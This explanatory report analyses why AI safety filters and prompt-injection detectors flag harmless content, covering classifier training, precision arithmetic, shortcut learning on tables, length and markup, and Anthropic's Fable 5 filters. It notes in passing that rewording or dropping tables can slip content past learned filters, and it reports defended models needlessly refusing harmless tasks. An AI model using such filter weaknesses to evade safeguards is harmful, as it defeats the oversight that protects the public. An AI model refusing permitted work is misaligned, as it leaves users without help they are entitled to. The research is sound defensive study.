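# What recurring false positives and user workarounds reveal about an AI safety filter

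## How a safety rule becomes an automatic filter

A safety filter is an automatic classifier that scores a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, and blocks or reroutes it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run large chatbots use such filters to enforce written rules about dangerous subjects, especially biological and chemical weapons, in addition to whatever the chatbot itself learned in training about refusing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described their filters, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, summarises the three descriptions. All such filters make mistakes, and a harmless request or answer that the filter flags is called a false positive. A recurring false positive is a kind of harmless content that a filter flags far more often than harmless content in general. People who run into one often try a rewording, which changes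 the phrasing or layout of the request but keeps its meaning, and this sometimes gets through.

This sequence is older than chatbots. When the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, residents of the town of Scunthorpe could not open accounts because four letters in the town's name spell an obscenity. According to *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016), AOL's support staff told a customer who asked why that his town now had a different name for sign-in purposes. The New Daily (2018) gives that name as "Sconthorpe". Blocking innocent text because of a string of letters inside it is now called the Scunthorpe problem.

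AOL's filter blocked a harmless entry and then accepted it after a small spelling change, which revealed nearly everything about how the filter worked. Both spellings stood for the same town, so meaning cannot have made the difference. The changed vowel broke up an obscene string, so AOL's software must have been rejecting any entry that contained that string, whereas AOL wanted to reject obscene entries. The inference is easy because somebody had typed the rule in, and a string is either in the text or it isn't. A present-day safety filter has no list of banned strings to uncover. It has learned from examples and produces a score, and people make many decisions between the company's purpose and the notice on the user's screen. Any of those decisions can cause a false positive.

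### From intention to threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the series, describing how Anthropic built filters for its Claude models. The company began with the fairly narrow intention of stopping people without expertise from getting reliable, detailed help with most of the steps in making a weapon of mass destruction. It did not intend to block general knowledge. The specification, meaning everything the filter is supposed to enforce, consists of that intention, the written rule that expresses it and the labelled examples that illustrate the rule.

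The written rule is a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and disallowed content. For chemical weapons, disallowed content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

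A rule can turn out too broad when it is written as a list. The intention concerns what a person will do with the help, but a list can name only subjects and tasks, and many of those are dual use, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against isolating toxins would have caught that work. Designers may also want some of the breadth as a safety margin, blocking content that is probably harmless to let less of the harmful content through. Whether or not the breadth is intended, it leads to more harmless requests being blocked. Using the same improved training method, Sharma and colleagues recorded 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals under a constitution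 for chemical weapons and a false-positive rate of about 1.74% under one that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but one would expect the figure to be higher when a rule covers more subjects.

The next step turns the constitution into labelled examples, because the constitution cannot itself score text. A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests writes queries for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). To limit false positives, the team added harmless queries written by contractors rather than taken from users' conversations.

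The fault here is unrepresentative training examples. If real users send a kind of harmless material that neither the generating model nor the contractors covered, the filter has to extrapolate from the examples it was trained on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists training data closer to production traffic among the likely ways to improve a later version of the filter.

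Then comes the training itself. The team takes an existing language model and trains it further on the examples. One classifier reads requests and another reads answers while the chatbot is still writing them. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the second classifier estimates

p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ),

the probability that the finished answer will be harmful (*y* = 1), given the first *k* tokens. Training penalises the distance between this estimate and the label of the finished answer, at every *k*. As a result the innocuous opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues worked through what follows when two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them goes on to harm: the ordinary penalty pushes the score of the shared opening towards 0.5, although there is nothing wrong with it. They therefore changed the penalty so that it bears mostly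 on the places where the classifier is most confident of harm. The classifier can then give the opening a low score at almost no cost, and pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

A second fault at this step, harder to fix with a formula, is that training favours any property that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, even one unrelated to the danger. A proxy feature is a property, such as length, layout or a particular word, that correlated with harm in the training data but doesn't make anything harmful. A classifier that relies on one can do very well on examples like those it trained on and still have learned the wrong thing.

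Somebody must pick a cut-off to turn the score into a decision. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false positive rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded system's. The limit was 5% on WildChat's single-turn queries, and an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a test set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

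A filter may refuse harmless requests because its threshold is cautious, though that caution may not be a fault. An early prototype, which the team built primarily for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The improved filter for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Between the two versions, the team moved the threshold, but it also narrowed the subject, lengthened the list of allowed content and varied the training examples more. We therefore can't tell which change reduced the false positives, even though the company explained what it did.

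In the simplest case, the filter blocks the user's request or cuts the answer off partway. Anthropic's Claude Fable models, launched in June 2026, mostly send the flagged request to a less capable model and notify the user of the change. OpenAI also acts against the account. It sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, and a customer organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. More than one classifier may be responsible for a block. At OpenAI, according to *Exstill*, a fast classifier first picks out exchanges by topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer.

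The trigger also doesn't have to be something the user wrote. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Claburn (2026) reported a complaint from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller, that the filter had flagged a session in which he had typed only "hello!". He had also ruled out files and tool calls. The same thing happened on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, so the word itself was unlikely to be the cause, and rewording it would not have helped him find the fault.

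### Three neighbouring terms

Writers on AI safety have named several ways a rule can fail to serve its purpose, and each has an everyday example in school.

Misgeneralization is learning a rule that fits the training examples but differs from the intended rule on new cases. A pupil misgeneralizes if they notice that the longest option was correct on every practice paper and so tick the longest option in the exam.

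Specification gaming is meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a pupil might pad their writing to reach a required 1,000 words.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people select or optimise for it. Exam marks are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school bases teachers' pay on them. The teachers then drill pupils for the exam, and marks rise faster than knowledge.

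AOL's filter applied its rule exactly, but the rule was poor. This is not an example of any of the three, because nobody had trained the filter, the people of Scunthorpe were not trying to defeat it, and no measure had become less reliable under pressure.

### Why most flags can be wrong

How often a filter errs sounds like one quantity and is really several. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags (an exchange being a request together with its answer). A false negative is a harmful exchange that the filter misses, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses. Precision is the share of the filter's flags that are correct. Precision depends on both error rates and also on something outside the filter altogether, namely how common harm is in the traffic. If *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *c* the share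 of those that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

In a hypothetical set of one million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them. The filter also flags 0.05% of the other 999,900 exchanges. Although that rate is very low, it produces about 500 false alarms, compared with 95 correct ones. The table shows two variations.

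| Harmful exchanges per million | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | about 16% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | about 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | about 495 | about 95% |

The two rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer two-stage filter refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the earlier 0.38%, though a refusal rate includes justified refusals as well as mistaken ones.

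When harmful exchanges are rare enough, most of the flags from almost any filter will be false alarms, however well its designers wrote the rule. In the first row, the filter lets 99.95% of harmless exchanges through, yet about five in six of its flags are wrong. For even half of those flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%. In the third row, the rule, training and threshold are the same, but nineteen in twenty flags are correct because harmful exchanges make up a larger share of the traffic.

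The total number of refusals is also weak evidence of a filter's quality because designers can choose it when they set the threshold. For several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each classifier until it refused 0.1% of WildChat. Under that procedure, a filter with an excellent specification and one with a bad specification will both refuse one ordinary conversation in a thousand, but the bad one will miss more harm and refuse different harmless conversations.

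### Where the errors fall

The distribution of false positives is therefore more informative than their number, since a high number alone doesn't show that the specification is bad. Suppose the 500 false flags in the first row are spread across cookery, tax law, poetry and other topics, roughly in proportion to how much people ask about each. We can learn little from them, because any threshold will catch some stray cases. Now suppose 300 of the 500 come from pharmacy students revising for exams, who account for 1,000 of the million exchanges. The filter flags 30% of what they send and 0.02% of other harmless traffic. The overall rate is still 0.05%, so a company that watched only that figure would not notice how often the filter flags these students.

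*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated test, found a lopsided distribution of this kind. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Claude Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43. That total depends heavily on which subjects the tester chose, so the breakdown by subject is more informative. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject on a single occasion are too few to establish a precise block rate, or to draw conclusions from the gap between school biology and virology. But if every question had had the same 36% chance of being blocked, the chance of losing all 15 in school biology would have been about one in five million, so something about biology triggered the filter. The counts don't show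 whether it had learned a proxy or was applying a rule that Anthropic had deliberately made broad.

When a filter matches strings, a few near misses can help identify the string it blocks. In May 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, dominated the political news for days, but his name stayed off Twitter's list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a Guardian report that traced this to the site's anti-pornography filter. Misspellings did trend, among them "cummnings", "dominiccummigs" and "sackcummimgs". All three contain "cum", so that string alone cannot have been the trigger. The correct surname also contains "cumming", which the misspellings lack. Twitter's filter was probably matching either that sequence or the whole surname. These examples cannot show which, but a different word containing "cumming" could.

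That kind of reasoning works only for a filter in which a single letter decides the result, regardless of the rest of the text. In a learned classifier, changing the wording changes a score by an amount that depends on the rest of the text, and the user sees only whether the score crossed the threshold.

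## How a filter comes to react to length, layout or vocabulary

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a classifier learns to rely on a proxy feature, such as a word, a table or an extra paragraph. A small calculation shows how ordinary training gives such a feature weight even when every label is correct.

### A constructed example

Suppose a team trains an answer filter on 2,000 answers about chemistry, half of them harmful and half harmless. The language model that wrote the harmful answers often put quantities in tables, so 800 of the 1,000 harmful answers contain a table, compared with only 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The tables don't make the answers harmful, since the same quantities would be just as useful to a poisoner in a sentence.

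At the start, the classifier gives every answer a 50% probability of being harmful. Training compares each probability with the label and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the difference, without checking why a feature and harm go together. Of the 900 answers with tables, the 800 harmful ones push the weight for "has a table" up and the other 100 push it down, so it rises. The weight stops rising when the classifier gives an answer with a table an 89% probability of being harmful, which matches the share of such answers that are harmful (800 of 900).

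If the table is the only feature, the classifier has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *wx*,

where *p* is the probability of harm, *x* is 1 for an answer with a table and 0 for one without, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of harm. The odds are 800 to 100 with a table and 200 to 900 without, so a table multiplies the odds by 36. That factor is the odds ratio, and the weight *w* is its logarithm, ln 36, or about 3.6. A filter that flags everything above 50% will flag every answer with a table and nothing else. It gets 800 harmful and 900 harmless answers right, an accuracy of 85%.

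The team then puts the filter into service. Users ask for timetables, price comparisons and revision notes, and 20% of the harmless answers they receive contain tables. The filter flags all of these, so its false positive rate is 20%, twice what it was on the training examples. The team would not have discovered this by testing the filter beforehand on answers from the same language model, because its accuracy on those would again have been about 85%.

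A real filter picks up many features, and learning a more predictive one does not necessarily reduce the weight it gives to tables. Suppose the filter also detects mentions of a dangerous procedure, which occur in 95% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones, and that within each group tables are equally common with and without such a mention. Training then gives the mention a weight of ln 361, about 5.9, and the weight for tables stays at 3.6. The resulting probabilities are as follows.

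| Mentions the procedure | Has a table | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.2% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | No | 81% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.3% |

If the threshold is 90%, a table cannot get an innocent price comparison blocked. But a student's revision sheet that mentions the procedure for a harmless reason scores 81% as prose, which passes, and 99.3% as a table, which is blocked. A student who noticed this might conclude that the filter blocks tables, although mentioning the procedure added more to the score than the table did. The proxy also makes the filter less safe, because a harmful answer without a table also scores 81% and passes.

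The table loses its weight only when it adds no information about the label to what the other features supply. The team could achieve this by adding harmless answers with tables until tables were as common in harmless answers as in harmful ones. The odds ratio would then be 1, and its logarithm 0. But someone would first have to suspect that the filter was reacting to tables.

### When the test shares the flaw

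In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how far an ordinary test can mislead a team about this. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets held jailbreaks or requests for harmful content, others held prompt injections (instructions planted in material to hijack an AI system that reads it), and several held only ordinary text. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt, then tested them in two ways. The usual test shuffles all the prompts together and holds some back for testing. The stricter one holds back a whole dataset, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each dataset, with two closely related ones merged to leave 17.

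With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the usual test gave a nearly perfect AUC of 0.996, while the stricter test gave 0.912. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Across four language models, the usual test overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The most telling dataset for false positives is a collection of harmless business emails from the energy company Enron. Office email was a recurring false positive for a classifier that had not trained on any of these emails. It wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, compared with only 0.4% of a dataset of everyday questions and instructions that it also had not seen in training. A classifier that had trained on some Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of a separate set, though the two Enron figures come from different samples.

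The datasets themselves invite shortcuts. Six of them are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any sign of which dataset a prompt came from also gives away its label. Such signs are plentiful, since a second classifier, trained to name the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. To find out which features depended on them, Fomin retrained the main classifier without each dataset and compared the weights. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

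*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ).

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1. In the constructed example, if all the harmful answers with tables had come from one dataset, the weight on tables would fall sharply when that dataset was left out. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama, or 28%. On Google's Gemma-3-27B the figure was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 56%.

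Fomin does not blame the 14 features for the gap between the two tests, because deleting them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features made up for the loss. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signs that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about harm too. That makes shortcuts hard to remove afterwards, and none of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

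### Vocabulary

A suspicious word is the easiest proxy for harm to imagine. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) alters a request for four synonyms of "happy" so that the user wants synonyms to "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the request, but Latent Guard, a monitor that reads a language model's activations for signs of harm, flagged it when reading at the end of the user's instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused the same request, and the monitor flagged it only at a later reading, just before the model's reply. The paper attributes the first flag to the word and the second to the model's needless refusal, which the monitor detected. So even when a request contains an obviously suspicious word, a filter built on another model may be reacting to that model's mistake instead.

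A single request cannot show that a classifier depends on a word in general. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a systematic way to check. A language model first proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for a text, such as whether it contains "never". Statistical tests, repeated on a separate part of the data, keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label. Another language model then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for that label falls. Only a reliable fall counts as evidence that the classifier uses the pattern.

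The editing stage matters because a classifier may not use every correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava first tried the method on a standard task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten suspicious patterns in the data. BERT, an older language model much used for classification, depended on nine of them, and a related model, RoBERTa, depended on six, although both had trained on the same examples. One pattern had an odds ratio of about 10 and affected neither model. The table in the constructed example has an odds ratio of 36, which would be a strong reason to suspect that a real neural network used the pattern, but would not prove it.

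They then tested the detection of toxic online comments, a task closer to safety filtering. Six of the ten patterns they found contained words for demographic groups, and both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on all ten when the edits removed overlapping patterns together. Under a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still depended on nine. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy on the worst of sixteen combinations of demographic group and label was 59.0%. This is good evidence that a classifier meant to catch harmful language can react to harmless words. However, 6 of 100 audited edits did not preserve the correct label, and BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than the models behind current commercial filters.

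A word that predicts a label isn't always a shortcut, though. Ravuru and Srivastava found many such words in film reviews and similar texts, where the task was to tell praise from criticism, but none of the 13 they could test was a shortcut. They had expected this, because words of praise are much of what makes a review favourable. The name of a nerve agent is a harder case for a safety filter, because it appears in harmless history essays but is also part of what makes a request for a synthesis route dangerous. A filter should therefore give it some weight.

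Keywords also appear to affect refusals in models trained to resist prompt injection without a separate filter. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, collected 61 harmless technical passages with phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, refused none of them. After training with either of two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, the models refused between 25% and 71%.

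On 289 attacks, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and to 26.7% with SecAlign. If the defences had simply made the model more cautious, as a lower threshold does for a filter, that rate would have risen. A model that had come to rely on keywords would be expected to refuse more harmless text and fewer attacks, because Li and Zhao wrote the attacks to avoid the usual keywords and picked harmless passages that contained them. For the same reason, the percentages overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

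Li and Zhao's more dramatic result is weaker evidence. They gave the models 97 harmless office and travel tasks to carry out as agents, which use software tools over several steps. The defended models failed at the first step, before reading any outside material, on 47% to 77% of the tasks, compared with about 3% for the originals. Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcut learning as well. With SecAlign, nearly all the failures were refusals, which fits their explanation. With StruQ, most were malformed commands, which could just mean that the extra training had damaged the models' ability to write commands. Such training also does not have to cause this many failures. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on Llama-3.1-8B, failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks and refused 0.2% of harmless passages.

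### Layout

The closest measured case to the table example comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a test of fifteen publicly downloadable prompt-injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 24.6% of about 2,500 harmless excerpts from READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. The flagged excerpts contained few instructions but many HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's false positive rate fell to 5.6%, and the rate for another detector, ProtectAI v2, fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

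Most of PIGuard's false alarms on READMEs therefore depended on the markup. Liu removed tables, badges and links together, so the number that depended on tables is unknown. Stripping markup also shortens the text, which could account for part of the change.

A second, cleaner comparison involves YAML, a format in which AI agents often receive information from their tools and each value has a label in front of it. When a tool returned a "message" field with the value "Password updated.", PIGuard gave this harmless confirmation the maximum score of 1.00. On a set of such outputs, removing the labels and leaving the values cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught stayed at about 73% to 74%. At the usual threshold, the labels were therefore causing false alarms and contributing almost nothing to detection, as we would expect if PIGuard was using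 them as a proxy for an attack.

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, so testing on ordinary prose would not have exposed the problem. It flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one simulated environment and 66.9% in another. Liu attributes such differences to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's published training data include 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a well-known collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed instructions from that collection inside tool outputs, this training did not help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

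Stripping markup may alter a text in other ways, a problem that an experiment on guards for AI agents avoids. These guards read each action an agent proposes, such as booking a hotel, and approve or block it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, took actions written in JSON, another format with labelled values, and had a program rewrite each one as a line of Python and as a shell command, the kind typed into a terminal. Software then translated every rewritten action back and checked that it matched the original exactly. The user's request, the preceding conversation and the effect of the action all stayed the same. As a control, the experiment also included changes that should not matter, such as adding blank spaces.

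TS-Guard, a guard trained on JSON, blocked 7.8% of harmless actions in the original format and 29% when the same actions were written as shell commands. That added 196 wrongly blocked actions out of 868. The guard also caught slightly more of the harmful actions, so part of the change looks like a general tendency to block more, but its average accuracy over harmful and harmless actions fell from 90% to 83%. Writing the actions in Python had only about a quarter of the effect, and the experiment doesn't show why.

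Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested five specialised guards, and rewriting the same material in the shell format raised the false positive rates of four of them by 21 to 47 percentage points. Three of those four normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions, and they performed poorly here even before the rewriting, with one already blocking 63% of harmless actions. The fourth, TS-Guard, is therefore the fairest example of the effect.

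The fifth guard, StepGuard, hardly changed, although it comes from the same group as TS-Guard and was also trained on JSON. Its developers used pairs of examples with the same context but different actions. In the constructed example, the equivalent would be pairing a harmful answer with a harmless one and putting tables in both, so that a table would not indicate which was harmful. This pairing may explain why StepGuard was steady, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five guards are too few to identify the cause.

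### Length

Research on length has mostly concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train these models on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined such choices between answers to medical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. They also tended to score lower on safety, so the extra length did not reflect safer advice in this setting.

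Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of their method on RewardBench 2, a preference dataset in six parts, and found several patterns of this kind. In one part, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than words, and they predicted the rejected answer. In the factual accuracy part, headings predicted the label. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. The length and formatting results agree with earlier work on reward models by Singhal and colleagues and in *From Lists to Emojis*. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model at this point, so their results show what a model could learn from the data, not what any model has learned.

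Although reward models don't block anyone, these studies bear on safety filters because both kinds of system learn from labelled text, where labels can evidently correlate with length and layout. The direction of the effect depends on the data. Longer answers tend to win in the medical comparisons and lose in one part of RewardBench 2, so we can't infer from reward models alone that a safety filter will be harsher on long answers.

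A safety filter could plausibly become harsher on long replies because of the examples used to train it. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal is usually brief and formulaic. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two chatbots 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of the replies to harmful instructions from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct began "I cannot provide information". If a team used refusals like these as its harmless examples, and full answers to the same requests as its harmful ones, the filter could tell the two groups apart quite well by length alone. No company has reported building a filter in exactly this way, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

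Length can also have a real link to danger. A complete laboratory procedure is longer than a vague outline, and its detail makes it more dangerous. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, the rate of inaccurate or harmful answers rose sharply when the medical case description was longer, probably because longer cases were more complicated. A filter that gives some weight to length may therefore be using a rough but partly valid indicator.

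One precaution is to compare any detector with a simple baseline that uses only length. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) did this for a score calculated from the activations of language models. For one of the outcomes the score was meant to predict, a formula using only response length did better on three of four model families. This removes the reason to think that the score measured anything more useful than length, though it does not prove that the score was measuring length. The paper also describes estimating a detector's score from the number of words and characters, subtracting the estimate, and testing whether the remainder still predicts the outcome.

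Some filters will flag long answers more often even if they have learned nothing about length. A streaming filter scores an answer repeatedly while the chatbot is writing it, as Anthropic's answer classifier does, and a single score above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. If each of *n* scores independently has a small probability *q* of being a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

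1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 0.01%, a harmless answer of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of triggering the filter, and one of 2,000 tokens has about an 18% chance. Neighbouring scores in a real answer tend to be similar, so the true chance would rise more slowly with length. *TRACE* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, most of the false positives from each of two streaming detectors fell in the longest fifth of the harmless answers. A user of such a filter might find that asking for a shorter answer helps, and wrongly suspect that the training examples caused the problem.

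### What is known about commercial filters

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a commercial safety filter reacts to the length of a harmless text or to a table in it. Liu left out commercial detectors because they are closed, and the other experiments on filters used research classifiers or models that anyone can download. The claim that the filters of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google react to length or layout is an inference from related systems. The inference is reasonable because these companies also train classifiers on labelled examples, but some of the related systems did not show the fault.

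Large general-purpose models were the steadiest guards in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same actions, rewriting an action as Python or a shell command never changed either model's error rates by more than 3.4 percentage points. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors are small, but in Liu's tests they flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs. A commercial filter could resemble these models or TS-Guard. Anthropic makes its filters by training a language model further on examples of harm, as the developers of the specialised guards did. StepGuard's results suggest that the choice of examples may matter more than specialised training itself.

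Another detector gave almost no false alarms on text with an unusual layout. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes HERALD, which follows a prompt through the successive layers of a language model and measures how strongly each layer's activations point towards harm. With four language models, HERALD passed every harmless prompt in a set of programming tasks and a set of school mathematics problems. Its average false positive rate over seven kinds of harmless task was below 1.5%. Code looks very different from ordinary prose, so a detector that reacted to unusual layout alone would have flagged some of it.

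But these prompts are far from any dangerous subject. In the constructed example, when an answer did not mention the dangerous procedure, a table raised the estimated probability of harm from 1.2% to 30%, which is still below most thresholds, so the answer would pass. The table changed the outcome only for answers whose subject already put them near the threshold.

The unsigned test of Claude Fable 5 leaves the same possibility open. All of its questions were multiple-choice, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics triggered a block, so that layout alone cannot have been enough to trigger one. It could still have raised the scores of the biology questions. Finding out would require putting the same harmless biology questions to the filter in several layouts and comparing how often it blocked each version.

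## Telling a proxy from a broad rule or a deliberate margin: the Claude Fable 5 filters

A filter that keeps blocking one kind of apparently harmless request may have learned a proxy, but there are other possible causes. Its designers may have written a broad rule or set a cautious threshold. The text may not show what the requests are for, or the people who labelled them harmless may have been wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy and tends to produce a different pattern of blocked requests. The filters on Claude Fable 5 are useful for comparing these patterns because Anthropic announced at the start that they would block too much and has since revised them.

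### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Where the false positives fall | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy | On texts with some surface feature, across subjects | Matched texts with and without the feature get the same result |
| Broad written rule | Throughout the written category, stopping at its edge | Many harmless texts inside the category pass |
| Safety margin | Mostly close to harmful content, thinning out with distance | Remote texts get blocked as often as close ones |
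| Dual use | On requests that a harmful user could send word for word | Experts can tell the harmless requests from the text alone |
| Disputed labels | On texts whose label people disagree about | Independent readers agree that the texts are harmless |

Some mistakes by GLiGuard, a small filter that anyone can download, suggest that it relies on a proxy. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) reviewed a selection of its errors. The filter had flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and the remark "Like a gun?" as violence. The misjudged texts had no subject in common, but many contained a word that often goes with harm, such as "charge" or "punish". However, the researchers did not remove these words to see whether the flags disappeared.

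A filter that follows a broad written rule should block questions throughout the category the rule names, trivial ones as often as sensitive ones. Rewording should make little difference as long as the filter can still recognise the subject. Whether such blocks count as false positives depends on the definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Elsewhere Anthropic uses the term for benign prompts that the filter blocks, and this report does the same. A filter can therefore follow its rule exactly and still produce thousands of false positives. Under the *System Card*'s definition, a company could reduce its false positives just by widening the rule.

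A safety margin follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose a company considers a missed harmful request to be *L* times as costly as a needless block. If a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > 1 / (*L* + 1).

If letting a harmful request through is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If letting it through is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%, and the filter will block even requests that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately uses a safety margin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for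 any earlier model.

One could test for a margin by having experts rate how close harmless requests come to something dangerous, then comparing block rates across the ratings. A block rate that falls gradually as requests get further from danger would suggest a margin, while one that stays constant within a subject and drops suddenly at its edge would suggest a broad rule.

A deliberate margin can come from combining detectors as well as from setting a low threshold. GLiGuard has one detector for unsafe text in general and another for specific types of harm, and its developers treat a text as unsafe if either fires. Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect with F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught. Adding the second detector raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of plainly harmful prompts but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark,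 which has more borderline material. The developers kept the combination because it did best on average. Some of GLiGuard's false positives may therefore come from this choice rather than from what it learned about words.

A wide margin can also expose a proxy that would otherwise cause no false positives. In the constructed example of the chemistry filter, an innocent price comparison scored 30% as a table and 1.2% as prose, so lowering the threshold to 20% would block only the table. A company's statement that it chose a wide margin therefore doesn't rule out a proxy, and the margin may even make one more likely to show.

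Better training cannot remove all of a filter's errors on dual-use requests. Anthropic notes that some legitimate security work differs from harmful work only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The request may reveal neither. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about growing a virus, of whom 999 are developing a vaccine and one is planning an attack. A filter that sees only the text must treat all 1,000 alike, so it produces either 999 false positives or one miss. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text, such as proof that a user is a verified professional.

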